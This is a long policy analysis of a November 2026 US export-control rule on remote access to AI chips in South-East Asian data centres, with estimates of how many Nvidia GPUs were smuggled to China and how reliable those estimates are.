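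Washington turned to the remote use of chips in the summer of 2026. Wang (2026), in *US weighs limits on China's access to chips in overseas data centers*, expected new limits to create more compliance work for cloud providers in South-East Asia. By November the Commerce Department was under pressure over Megaspeed. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* suggested that publishing the rule could help the department answer its critics. A Reuters story carried by The Straits Times described the department as "scrambling" to show that it was acting after reports that it had ignored smuggling.

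The department issued the rule on 16 November, four days after Jensen Huang resigned from Nvidia. President Trump left for Asia the same day and was due to meet President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on the 19th.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the rule under its own name but announced that the National Security Council and the Treasury had ordered and written it. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American research institute, who had never before seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write. BIS officials still have to interpret and enforce the rule.

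The rule is "interim final", which means that it took effect immediately and the public can comment afterwards. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) notes that agencies often reserve this form for emergencies, and that the Commerce Department relied on a 2018 export control law to skip the usual consultation. Comments are due by 19 January 2027, and BIS could still change the rule in response.

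### The licence for five countries

A server maker in Taiwan must now apply to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for a licence before shipping Blackwell servers to an independent Malaysian company. The requirement covers exports and re-exports to the five countries and transfers within them. BIS said it chose the countries because of "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The commerce secretary can add countries after consulting the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser.

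Singapore and Malaysia have therefore lost their advantage over Vietnam, where the same servers have needed a licence since 2023.

The country licence is required for any quantity. A hospital in Penang that wants one server with eight H100s needs a licence just as a cloud company ordering a thousand does, unless a general exception in the regulations applies. Goods already on their way when the rule took effect could qualify for a 30-day grace period.

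Companies with a head office or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt. If Microsoft orders servers for a data centre in Johor, the seller doesn't need a country licence but must report the transaction. According to Stan, the reports are monthly. They will give BIS a regular record of what American companies receive in the region, although BIS has the least reason to suspect these buyers.

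The exemption also gives American cloud companies a commercial advantage. A Malaysian competitor that wants the same machines for the same customers has to wait for a licence and may not get one.

### The licence for data centres with Chinese customers

The second requirement depends on who uses the chips. A seller needs a licence if it has "knowledge" that the chips will go into a data centre that gives companies from Macau or Country Group D:5 access to more than 12,000,000 TPP. D:5 contains more than 20 countries, but in practice the requirement mostly concerns China. A company counts as Chinese if its head office or ultimate parent is in China, so ByteDance cannot avoid the rule by signing the contract through a subsidiary in Singapore.

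The rule covers data centres "wherever located", and whether it applies depends on where the customer has its head office. A data centre in Japan or Germany therefore needs a licence on the same terms as one in Johor. Some early coverage, including Johnson's, wrongly placed the restricted data centres in the arms-embargoed countries themselves.

The exemption for American companies applies only to the country licence. A US cloud company that wants to serve ByteDance from Johor above the threshold therefore still needs a data-centre licence for its chips. If the company serves ByteDance from Virginia, the rule does not seem to apply, because it covers exports, re-exports and transfers abroad, not chips that an American company buys and uses at home.

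BIS will consider applications case by case, so the rule does not ban such rentals. It also requires exporters and data centres to investigate their customers, including any indirect Chinese ownership or control.

Commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos a social media user sees or the products a shopper is offered, are exempt. The Bureau of Industry and Security considers them less of a security threat. ByteDance and Alibaba both run large systems of this kind. But the GPUs that run them can also train language models, so an operator that relies on the exemption would need to know what its customer is computing, which it often cannot see.

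### How many chips reach the threshold

An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so it takes about 760 of them to reach 12,000,000. It takes the same number of H200s, which have more and faster memory but the same processing speed. Nvidia rates the B200 at about 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of about 36,000.

The table also includes the A100, the oldest Nvidia chip that the controls cover in large numbers, and a chip at the top of the H200's class, with a TPP of 21,000. The law firm Pillsbury gives that figure as the ceiling for chips that exporters may seek to sell to China under the January 2026 policy.

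| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to reach 12,000,000 | Eight-GPU servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | about 2,400 | 300 |
| H100 or H200 | about 15,800 | about 760 | 95 |
| Fastest chip under the January 2026 policy | just under 21,000 | about 570 | 72 |
| B200 | about 36,000 | about 335 | 42 |

Nvidia also sells Blackwell chips in cabinets of 72. It takes five of these cabinets to cross the threshold, and ByteDance's planned cluster in Malaysia would have 500.

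The Chinese engineers who flew to Malaysia in 2025 with hard drives in their luggage had access to about 300 servers. The rental would have been almost exactly at the new limit if the servers contained A100s, and more than three times the limit if they contained H100s.

The threshold is low by industry standards. At 10 kilowatts each, 95 H100 servers draw about one megawatt, compared with the 1,400 megawatts of data-centre capacity that Teoh reported for Malaysia. Most rentals large enough to matter to ByteDance or Alibaba will need a licence.

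But the threshold limits the speed of computing, not the total amount. A Chinese developer can rent 750 H100s for as long as it likes. DeepSeek reported that training the model underlying R1 took about 2.8 million GPU-hours on H800s, which have the same peak speed as H100s. That would take about five months on 750 chips, instead of the two months DeepSeek needed with 2,048. The rule would have delayed a model like DeepSeek's without preventing it. The leading models of late 2026 take far more computing, so a cluster of this size would be much too slow for training them.

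BIS set the limit in TPP rather than number of chips. With each faster generation of hardware, a Chinese customer can therefore rent fewer chips without a licence, but the same amount of computing power.

The rule is less clear on how to add up several customers. Suppose a data centre in Johor rents 200 H100s to each of five unrelated Chinese companies. No single customer comes near the threshold, but together they have 1,000 chips. The introduction to the rule refers in one place to "an entity" and in another to "companies". Morrison Foerster listed the threshold and how to aggregate customers among the main points on which industry should consider commenting. Until BIS clarifies this, a cautious operator would count all its Chinese customers together.

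### Linked data centres and later changes of use

An operator could try to stay below the limit by splitting a cluster between buildings, so the rule also counts computing power across "linked data centres". These are sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data so that they work as a unit. Two halls in Johor with 500 H100s each, joined by fibre and managed as one cluster, count as 1,000 chips.

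A customer could still rent 700 H100s from one company in Johor and another 700 from an unconnected company in Batam, the Indonesian island near Singapore. If nothing joins the sites, each seems to be below the threshold. The customer could train two smaller models or use both sites to serve its users, but it could not easily train one large model across both, because the chips have to exchange results constantly during training.

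The rule also applies when the customers change after the chips arrive. Suppose an operator lawfully buys 1,000 H100s for a Japanese animation studio, and the studio leaves two years later. The operator needs a licence to reassign all 1,000 to a developer in Hangzhou. The chips have not moved, but US export law counts a change of end use within a foreign country as an in-country transfer. Morrison Foerster added that the requirement applies even to a holder who had no part in the original purchase, so selling the servers second-hand does not remove it.

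This definition lets the rule regulate the renting of computing power without calling it an export. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, the rule narrows the bureau's old position on cloud computing but does not entirely overturn it. A Chinese company that logs in to a server in Johor is still not importing anything, and the licence requirement falls on whoever supplies, owns or operates the chips.

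The rule requires the "owner, operator of the overseas data center, or other party making the transfer" to obtain a licence. In Malaysia these are often different companies, which have to work out which of them should apply.

A company also cannot avoid the rule by building American chips into a foreign product. US export law normally does not cover foreign-made goods with only a small share of American content, but Morrison Foerster found that this exception does not apply to the new control.

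### The 90 days for existing services

Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence. Applying for one by that date is not enough.

An operator that carries on without a licence will "face future export restrictions". That is a weaker threat than the penalties for an illegal export. It would worry a cloud company that plans to buy Nvidia's next generation of chips, but it matters much less to one that already has all the hardware it needs until its contracts end.

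The rule matters least to Megaspeed, because the United States has already cut off most of what it could threaten to withhold. Nvidia has refused to supply the company since June 2025, and the United States put it on the Entity List four days after the rule took effect. Reuters found that Megaspeed's agreements with Alibaba's Singapore unit cover computing capacity until 2028. If those services are running above the threshold, Megaspeed needs a licence to continue them after 17 February.

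### Nvidia's halt and the stalled loans

On 26 November the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers with its chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. Dell, Super Micro and others then told buyers that Nvidia would not allow their orders to ship, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026). The newspaper's sources did not know whether the halt would last only while the companies worked out how to comply, or longer. It is also unclear whether the halt covered American buyers, who are exempt from the country licence.

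The halt is relevant to Nvidia's argument that it cannot control what happens to its products after a sale. Dell and Super Micro had presumably already bought the chips in these servers, yet Nvidia could still stop the deliveries. Nvidia has no legal power over a server that Dell owns, but Dell depends on Nvidia for its next allocation of chips. Nvidia may not know who its indirect customers' own customers are, but it can stop hardware from reaching a whole country when it wants to.

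Lenders in Malaysia had become cautious before the rule appeared. On 13 November banking executives told Teoh that about half of all financing deals for planned data centres had stopped and that they expected delays of up to six months while they waited for Washington. One investment banker said a data centre without GPUs has no computing power to sell, and that "no lender will touch you" once the US opens an investigation.

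The rule cannot be the only cause, because the banks were also reacting to the news about Megaspeed. Shares in YTL Power lost an eighth of their value that week, or RM5.5 billion, as investors tried to estimate how much of its business depended on Megaspeed, whose subsidiary used a data centre run by YTL Power's group.

Official figures also suggest that the boom was slowing well before the scandal. Teoh puts approved data-centre investment at RM95.8 billion for the first half of 2026, or 43.9% of all the investment Malaysia approved. The government's total for the first nine months was RM123.5 billion. If both figures count the same kinds of project, approvals fell from an average of about RM48 billion a quarter in the first half to about RM28 billion in the third quarter.

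### Singapore, Malaysia and China

Singapore initially responded that it was reviewing the rule, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026) reported on 17 November. Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral controls, so the rule creates no new offence there.

China's foreign ministry said in June 2025 that it opposed pressure on other countries to restrict their cooperation with Chinese companies. The new rule applies that pressure openly. The department will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion", and the rule lists possible consequences, including import restrictions, a lower status in the US export control system, and blacklisting the companies involved.

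Malaysia exports large quantities of electronics to the United States, so it has more to lose from import restrictions than from the chip licences. Trade minister Johari Abdul Ghani said on 18 November that the government was asking US officials to explain the licensing requirements and the treatment of data centres that serve third parties. Malaysiakini reported that the government would inform all 117 approved data-centre projects once Washington had officially communicated the requirements.

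On 1 December, Johari asked the United States for a list of chip importers. Malaysian authorities were struggling to enforce the new rules because they had no proper records of the country's chip customers, according to CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026).

The request is surprising, because every import declaration names an importer. The New York Times found Megaspeed's subsidiary Speedmatrix in Malaysian customs records sold by a commercial database. The difficulty is probably that Malaysia requires no licence to import AI chips, so customs officials have had no reason to distinguish a server with eight B200s from an ordinary one. They would have to search the descriptions and values given for a very large number of shipments, and some of those entries would be vague or false.

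The United States may not have a full list either. It has records of exports from its own territory, but many servers went directly from Taiwan to Malaysia and needed no US licence before November. When the Commerce Department wanted to know what Megaspeed had bought, it had to ask Nvidia. Licence applications and the monthly reports on American buyers will fill this gap for new shipments. Nvidia and the server makers probably have the best records of older shipments, but these list the buyer, not the company that rents the machines.

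### The earlier cases under the new rule

The Aperia allegations show how the country licence could help. If the rule had applied in 2024, Dell and Super Micro would have needed a licence for each sale to Aperia International, and BIS could have asked why a Singapore company needed so many servers before they left the factory. The 41 alleged sales to Superphi and NJ Global Financial inside Singapore would have needed licences too. Anyone who sold without a licence would have broken US law, even if the servers never left Singapore.

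A licence application is less useful when the buyer's false story is plausible. If the buyer in the Super Micro case was OBON, as Bloomberg reported, the application would have named a partner of Thailand's national AI programme, and BIS might well have approved it. But BIS would at least have seen one Bangkok company place orders worth $2.5 billion over two years. A US official could then have asked for an inspection before the next batch, which is hard to do when only the seller can see the orders.

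ByteDance's planned cluster with Aolani Cloud is the clearest target of the rule. Any of the 500 cabinets that had not reached Malaysia by 19 November now need a licence because of both the destination and the customer. Those that were already running for ByteDance come under the 90-day deadline if there were enough of them.

The rule does little to stop shipments like those seized at Kuala Lumpur airport. A smuggler who hides goods from customs will not apply to BIS for a licence, so the requirement adds another offence but does not make the goods easier to find.

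### Enforcement, cost and relocation

Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) questions the choice of countries, the government's capacity to enforce the rule and the cost of complying with it.

The Megaspeed investigation gives some reason to doubt the capacity of BIS. The Commerce Department began it in 2024 and had announced no charges against the company by mid-November 2026. BIS now has to assess buyers across five countries and look for Chinese customers in data centres worldwide. It can reply that servers now need an official's approval before they ship, whereas under the old rules they shipped unless an official found a reason to stop them. If BIS is short of staff, approvals will at first be delayed, which hurts applicants more than it helps smugglers.

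That delay falls mostly on companies that have done nothing wrong. A Malaysian cloud company with only local customers has to pay lawyers, document its ownership and wait, while its lenders hesitate and its American competitors receive their servers. Experts told Teoh to expect higher compliance costs and longer delays. Supporters of the rule would answer that the companies in these cases also looked like ordinary buyers, and that BIS has to question both kinds of company to tell them apart. This is a fair reason for checking large orders but a weaker one for requiring a licence for a single server, since a smuggler would need a great many single-server orders to supply one useful cluster. BIS could reduce the burden by exempting small quantities, and companies can ask for this before 19 January.

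The trade can also move to countries the rule does not list. C4ADS traced some suspicious shipments through India to Hong Kong and China. In the New York case, a Super Micro co-founder allegedly asked a broker to order servers for Megaspeed through a Japanese company. Neither India nor Japan is one of the five listed countries. A distributor needs little more than an office and a bank account to start again elsewhere. The commerce secretary can add countries, but only after the government has noticed the new route.

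It is harder to move renting beyond the rule's reach, because the data-centre licence applies worldwide. ByteDance would gain nothing by moving its rentals from Johor to Osaka. A developer that cannot rent enough chips abroad can use Chinese chips, accept a smaller cluster or buy smuggled chips, and the rule makes smuggling more attractive than it was when renting was easy.

Operators that lose their Chinese customers in February 2027 may also want to sell their servers. Selling them to another Malaysian company now requires a US licence, and sending them to China would require both a US licence and a Malaysian permit. But the highest offers may come from buyers who want to avoid these requirements.

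## How large the flow to China is

Nobody has counted the Nvidia chips that reached China through Singapore and Malaysia. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, gives the most detailed estimate of smuggling to China by all routes. It puts the total at the equivalent of about 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Investigators who follow individual shipments through trade records have found only about $13 million of hardware, or a few hundred chips.

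The two figures are so far apart because the traced total counts only truthfully recorded shipments, while the estimate includes a guess at undetected ones. Customs statistics and the criminal cases give figures in between.

### Shipments and machines that investigators have traced

C4ADS found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs, worth about $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. The average shipment was worth about $268,000, roughly the price of one eight-GPU server at the average price of Megaspeed's imports. The total covers all three transit countries, so the shipments C4ADS traced through Malaysia were worth at most $13.4 million.

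Commercial data firms sell customs records from several Asian countries, and the description of the goods sometimes names the chip. An investigator can search for "A100", see who sent and received it, and look up what else those companies traded.

The open-source investigation group All Eyes on Wagner (2025) used this method to find six shipments of A100s and H100s to two Chinese companies, worth $642,060 in total. In July and October 2024, Etron Vietnam sent batches of eight and 16 A100s to a company in Hong Kong. According to the trade data, Vietnam gets A100s from Nvidia's Singapore branch by way of Taiwan, though the chips may never have been in Singapore. Some of the six shipments may also be among the 50 that C4ADS found, so adding the two totals could count them twice.

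Such searches miss misdeclared goods. They would not have found the servers that Malaysian customs seized in 2026, because the shippers had declared the servers as components.

C4ADS also looked for the chips in China, where universities and research institutes publish many of their purchases. Between July 2025 and January 2026, these institutions bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each. They bought the chips as part of much larger contracts, through companies without the usual credentials. Most of the buyers had ties to the Chinese government and the defence industry.

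The buyers were in Beijing, Shanghai, Xiamen, Kunming, Changchun and Nanjing, according to C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026). One contract it lists, for a medical AI system at Peking University's Health Science Centre, combined an Nvidia network switch with a Huawei server. The United States also controls exports of some network equipment, because fast connections let many chips work on one task.

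C4ADS believes its totals are almost certainly too low because they include only chips named in a document. For an earlier New York Times investigation, C4ADS searched more than 100,000 procurement documents. Even a complete search of such documents would miss private companies such as ByteDance, which do not have to publish their purchases and can afford far more chips than a university.

US court cases give more precise figures for some shipments. Prosecutors in Florida alleged that two men used a fake property company in Tampa to send Nvidia GPUs to China through Thailand and Malaysia. Fortune (2026) reported that 400 A100s reached China this way between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped two further attempts to send ten supercomputers with H100s and 50 separate H200s.

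The clearest link between Malaysia and a machine in China emerged at the end of November 2026, when Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server maker, identified a system with 72 Blackwell GPUs in Shanghai as one it had sold to a customer in Malaysia. Chinese documents listed the system as collateral for a loan of about $14 million, according to Radar Digital's *Gigabyte traces Blackwell chips from China to Malaysia* (2026). Gigabyte spokesman Vincent Liu confirmed the delivery to Malaysia at a press conference on 30 November, according to TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026).

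At the price reported for ByteDance's planned cluster, 72 GPUs would cost about $5 million. Either other assets also secured the loan, or the lender thought the system was worth nearly three times that much inside China. One system proves that diversion from Malaysia happened but is little help in estimating its scale.

### What customs statistics show

In March 2025 Malaysia's trade minister said the United States had asked the country to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips, according to Fortune (2025). Records from such monitoring would make a direct count possible, but Malaysia still lacks proper records of its chip customers, so researchers have to use general trade statistics.

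Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia rose from $3.4 million in March 2023 to $402 million in March 2024 and $1.87 billion in March 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. If all the March 2025 exports had been AI servers at the average price of Megaspeed's imports, they would have contained about 55,000 GPUs. The total for the first quarter of 2025 was $3.6 billion, almost as much as in all of 2024 (The Economist's *How China is still getting its hands on Nvidia’s gear*). In April, Malaysia imported another $2.74 billion from Taiwan. TrendForce (2025) noted that the final destination of these GPUs was unclear.

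Smuggling is only one possible cause of this growth. Malaysia was building data centres quickly, and buyers such as Megaspeed had reason to stock up before the AI Diffusion Rule was due to take effect.

Malaysia also makes servers. The Taiwanese manufacturer Wiwynn began mass production at a plant in Johor in 2023, and Super Micro began shipping from a new plant there at the end of 2024, with a capacity of up to 5,000 racks a month (TrendForce (2025)). Such plants import components and export finished servers, many of them to the United States or Europe, so they can look like re-export businesses in trade statistics.

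The customs categories are also too broad to isolate Nvidia hardware. The Economist described the Taiwanese exports as GPUs, while Tom's Hardware described almost the same amount for March as computer systems. The customs heading for computers includes laptops as well as AI servers, and the category for processors is broader still. In 2023 Singapore imported $27.0 billion of processors and Malaysia $11.9 billion, according to *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* by OEC, a trade data service. Hong Kong imported $61.2 billion, slightly more than Nvidia's entire revenue in fiscal 2024. Most of these processors must have been other companies' products, such as the chips in phones and ordinary computers.

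None of these figures shows what left Malaysia again.

### Comparing Chinese and Malaysian records

Every lawful shipment from Malaysia to China should appear twice, as a Malaysian export and as a Chinese import. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, published by Epoch AI in September 2026, compares the two sets of records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

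The $3.2 billion difference is in the direction smuggling would produce. A trader in Malaysia has a reason to hide AI servers from customs or give a false destination. The buyer in China has much less reason to hide them, because selling these chips is legal there.

However, the two countries can also record different amounts for honest trade:

- An importing country usually records where goods were made, while an exporting country records where it believes they are going. If a factory in Johor sells ordinary servers to a distributor in Hong Kong, which sells them on to Guangzhou, Malaysia records an export to Hong Kong and China an import from Malaysia.
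- Malaysia may leave goods in transit, or goods that only pass through a free zone, out of its export statistics.
- The importer's value includes freight and insurance, and perhaps the profit of a middleman.
- One side may classify a shipment as servers and the other as parts.

Much of the trade may also be in servers that need no US licence because they contain no restricted chips. Sales through Hong Kong might explain why the Chinese figure is six times the Malaysian one, but differences in freight costs or timing could hardly account for a gap that large.

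The comparison can also miss smuggled hardware. A server made in Taiwan and shipped through Malaysia will not count as an import from Malaysia if the Chinese importer declares its true origin. A server hidden from customs in both countries, or one that a distributor sends straight from Singapore to China, will not count either.

If the whole $3.2 billion had been spent on smuggled Nvidia servers, it would have bought about 94,000 GPUs at the average price of Megaspeed's imports. Epoch AI found that smuggled chips can cost one and a half times to twice the server maker's price, and at double the price the number falls to 47,000. The evidence supports little more than Juniewicz's statement that the data are "consistent with" smuggling.

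### The first estimate, for 2024

Using a model of chip smuggling, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, estimated in June 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000 (CNAS 2025). At the median, smuggled chips would have provided about 10% of the computing power China acquired that year for training AI models and 6% of the power it acquired for running them. The range for training was 1% to 40%.

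Some of the evidence comes from reporters who contacted dealers in China. In July 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 online distributors of banned chips and spoke to 25 of them. A month later the New York Times found a similar number and spoke to 11. Some sold dozens of chips a month, and one described a single order for 2,000.

The researchers could multiply the number of dealers by the average number of chips each sold. If 80 dealers sold an average of 1,750 chips a year, the total would be 140,000. But dealers may exaggerate their sales to attract customers, and two dealers may offer the same chips. The total would also exclude chips bought by companies that arrange their own imports.

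The estimate is now mainly of historical interest because it ends before Blackwell chips became widely available and before the largest known schemes peaked.

### How Epoch AI arrived at 660,000

Epoch AI's estimate, published in April 2026, covers smuggling up to the end of 2025 and measures computing power in H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which uses the same unit, defines it as a chip's peak speed in 8-bit operations divided by that of an H100. An A100 counts as about a third of an H100. Epoch AI's totals imply that it counted a B200 as about two and a half H100s, slightly more than the ratio of the TPP figures given earlier.

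H100-equivalents don't account for memory, which matters a great deal for running models. China legally imported almost $18 billion of H20s before the United States restricted them in April 2025, but these amount to only about 220,000 H100-equivalents because the H20 is slow at calculation for its price.

Epoch AI combined two estimates of the total. The first started from a list of about 157,000 chips that prosecutors or journalists had described as diverted or missing. These chips had the computing power of 282,000 H100s, and Super Micro and Megaspeed together accounted for almost nine-tenths of it.

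Epoch AI based its estimate for Megaspeed on Bloomberg's report that Nvidia had catalogued servers with the equivalent of about 86,000 of the 136,000 GPUs Megaspeed had imported, leaving about 50,000 uncatalogued. That is fewer than the number of Blackwell GPUs that Nvidia's staff had not seen at Megaspeed's data centres, so the two figures probably come from different inspections. Because the missing chips may be in a warehouse, Epoch AI assumed that anywhere from none to all of the 50,000 had gone to China.

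It assumed that between half and all of the $2.5 billion of Super Micro servers had gone to China. The indictment supports this, because prosecutors allege that most of the servers went to China and that the South-East Asian buyer could not have stored or used so many.

A simplified calculation with values from the middle of each range shows how the method works:

1. The list contains 282,000 H100-equivalents.
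2. Counting three-quarters of the Super Micro chips and half of the missing Megaspeed chips leaves about 190,000.
3. If 80% of what the allegations describe is accurate, about 153,000 remain.
4. If investigators and journalists have found only a quarter of all smuggling, the true total is about 610,000.

Epoch AI ran the calculation many times with random values for each uncertain number. This method gave a median of 530,000 and a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

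The last step, adjusting for the detection rate, affects the estimate most. The simplified calculation gives 1.5 million if investigators found 10% of the smuggling and 190,000 if they found 80%, which accounts for almost all of Epoch AI's range. There is little direct evidence for the detection rate. Epoch AI was guided by estimates that about 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud is detected. But a tax authority can audit a random sample of returns to see what it usually misses, and nobody has done this for chip shipments.

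A rate of 25% also implies that undiscovered schemes have moved three times as many chips as all the known ones. That is possible if there are many small smugglers, but less likely if most chips move in schemes the size of the Super Micro case, which are difficult to hide for long.

For its second method, Epoch AI multiplied the number of dealers in China by their sales, much as CNAS had done. It used a range of 38 to 150 dealers for 2024 and a wider one for 2025. It allowed for higher sales per dealer between April and July 2025, when the United States had blocked the H20 and, according to the Financial Times, dealers sold more than $1 billion of smuggled AI chips. One company, Gate of the Era, sold almost $400 million of them. The second method gave a median of about 700,000, and combining the two methods produced the final estimate of 660,000.

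The table compares Epoch AI's medians with earlier ones from CNAS for 2024 and from ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, for 2025. It counts actual chips of all types, with the 90% range in brackets.

| Year | Earlier estimate | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
| 2025 | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because all three estimates depend partly on the same interviews with dealers. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI borrowed much of its second method from CNAS. Their estimates of computing power differ more. Epoch AI's total for the two years is almost 50% higher than ChinaTalk's 452,000 H100-equivalents, largely because Epoch AI assumed that about half the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells.

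### The share of China's computing power

According to Epoch AI, 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents would be about a third of China's computing power for AI and 3% of the world's. At the high end of Epoch's range, more than half of China's AI computing power would be smuggled. At the low end, smuggling would be a secondary source of that computing power, and most of it would already have led to an indictment or an investigation.

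ChinaTalk estimated a larger total for China, about 2.7 million H100-equivalents, by adding up legal imports, smuggled chips, domestic production and the use of Western cloud services. In a follow-up, ChinaTalk estimated how much computing power China's AI industry needed and got 2.8 million, though with much more guesswork. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate would be about a quarter of either total. In October 2026, Epoch AI used customs and production data to estimate that about 10% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 had ended up in China, including Chinese-made chips (Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*).

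Neither CNAS nor Epoch AI estimated how much of the smuggling passed through South-East Asia. On Epoch AI's list, about 95% of the computing power comes from cases involving a company or route in the region: Super Micro, Megaspeed, Aperia, Li Ming and the fake property company in Florida. Without Super Micro, whose buyer was reportedly Thai, the share is about 45%, nearly all of it from Megaspeed.

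Multiplying 660,000 by either percentage would be misleading. The list shows where investigators have found large schemes, and the United States has looked especially hard at this region. The list is less likely to include chips that individual travellers or small traders carried into Hong Kong.

### The cases in one unit

The table below converts the evidence into numbers of GPUs and compares it with Nvidia's revenue of $215.9 billion in fiscal 2026. It counts each server as eight GPUs. Where a source gives only a value or only a number of chips, the table uses the average price of Megaspeed's imports, about $34,000 per GPU, including a share of the server's price.

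| Evidence | Value | GPUs | Compared with Nvidia's revenue | Where the hardware went |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases by Chinese institutions | $1.7 million | 56 | 0.001% | China |
| The 50 shipments C4ADS traced | $13.4 million | about 390 | 0.006% | Hong Kong and China |
| Servers seized in Malaysia in 2026 | $25 million | 816 | 0.01% | Stopped at the airport |
| The 917 servers in the Aperia case | $250 million | 7,336 | 0.1% | Unknown |
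| Super Micro servers, April–May 2025 | $510 million | 15,000 | 0.2% | Allegedly China |
| Megaspeed's unlocated GPUs | $1.7 billion | 50,000 | 0.8% | Unknown |
| All the Super Micro buyer's servers | $2.5 billion | 74,000 | 1.2% | Allegedly mostly China |
| Gap between Chinese and Malaysian records | $3.2 billion | up to 94,000 | 1.5% | China, if the records are right |
| Epoch AI's median for 2025 | $9.5 billion | 280,000 | 4.4% | China |

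The percentages compare sizes and are not shares of Nvidia's sales, because several cases began before fiscal 2026 and server prices include other companies' parts and profits. The comparison works best for Epoch AI's 2025 estimate, since Nvidia's fiscal 2026 covers almost the same months. The estimate's 90% range is equivalent to 1.7% to 12% of Nvidia's revenue.

Adding up the rows would count some hardware more than once. The $510 million is part of the $2.5 billion, and Epoch AI's estimate includes the known cases. The same server can also appear in a US indictment when it leaves South-East Asia, in Chinese customs data when it arrives, and in a reporter's interview with the dealer who sells it. Epoch AI could not tell how many of the chips in the Financial Times investigation were also in the Super Micro case, which is one reason to average the two methods' estimates rather than add them.

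The Aperia row provides a check on the assumed price per chip. Epoch AI divided the US$390 million that Singapore's prosecutors mentioned in March 2025 into $250 million for Aperia and $140 million for Li Ming. It assumed a price of $25,000 per chip, and so estimated that Aperia's share was about 10,000 chips. The later charges cover 917 servers, which suggests fewer chips. If those servers were the $250 million of hardware, which prosecutors have not confirmed, each GPU cost about $34,000, the same as in Megaspeed's imports.

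A much larger claim about Megaspeed appeared in November 2026. According to *Nvidia faces deepening scrutiny over China chip ties, CEO affair* (2026), Jensen Huang's relationship with Alice Huang allegedly helped at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips reach China, which would be about 220,000 GPUs. That exceeds Megaspeed's $4.6 billion of imports, much of which Nvidia's staff found outside China. The claim can be true only if it includes other companies, later purchases or chips that Chinese customers rented.

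### Why rented chips need a separate count

Epoch AI's smuggling estimate excludes chips abroad that Chinese companies used remotely, which could be a large amount. The cluster in Malaysia that ByteDance planned to rent from Aolani Cloud would have 36,000 Blackwell GPUs, equivalent to about 90,000 H100s. That is about a seventh of Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling.

*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates how much computing power was available to rent worldwide. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon chips sold from 2022 to 2025 came to about 20 million H100-equivalents. About 9 million remained after subtracting chips in China, chips owned by companies that do not rent them out, and chips set aside for leading American AI developers. This is the most that Chinese customers could have rented. Most of it served other customers, and it includes data centres far from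 South-East Asia.

Chinese firms' actual use is difficult to measure because they can rent servers through companies registered in other countries. One Chinese company, whose engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives, first rented servers from a Malaysian operator through a subsidiary in Singapore. The operator then asked it to register a company in Malaysia to avoid scrutiny, according to Tom's Hardware. A count of the operator's contracts by customer country would have listed the company as Singaporean at first and later as Malaysian.

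In November 2026 researchers reported traces of Blackwell chips in Chinese AI models (Outlook India, *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models*, 2026). This is evidence that Chinese developers used such chips, but it does not show whether the chips were in China, because a developer could have produced the same model on smuggled chips in Shanghai or rented ones in Johor.

Double counting is most likely with Megaspeed. A chip that Alibaba used in Malaysia could not have been in China at the same time, so Megaspeed's full 136,000 GPUs cannot count as both rented and smuggled. If an operator rented out a server for a year and then sold it to a smuggler, the server would belong in both totals, but for different periods.

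### Nvidia's denials

In 2025 Nvidia said "there is no evidence of chip diversion". Tom's Hardware responded that China had a healthy black market in smuggled Nvidia chips, supplied through subsidiaries and other companies in nearby countries.

Nvidia could have meant that it had no evidence of its own. PC Gamer's account of the Financial Times investigation, *Financial Times report suggests chip smugglers shifted an alleged $1 billion worth*, repeated that there was no evidence that Nvidia was involved in the sales or knew about them. That is compatible with the newspaper's finding that the sales took place.

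The denial was already hard to defend factually in 2025, and it is wrong now. In a US case over the company Hao Global, a plea agreement supports the conclusion that 1,776 H100s reached China. The broker in the Super Micro case has also pleaded guilty, and by December 2026 Nvidia itself was examining possible export control violations.

Nvidia's inspections are a better argument, because its staff found most of Megaspeed's GPUs. But a broker called William told reporters that a $120 million order for a Chinese appliance company was large enough to trigger a compulsory visit by Nvidia. Epoch AI included the order's 2,400 chips in its list of smuggled hardware. If the broker's account is true, the visit did not keep the chips out of China.

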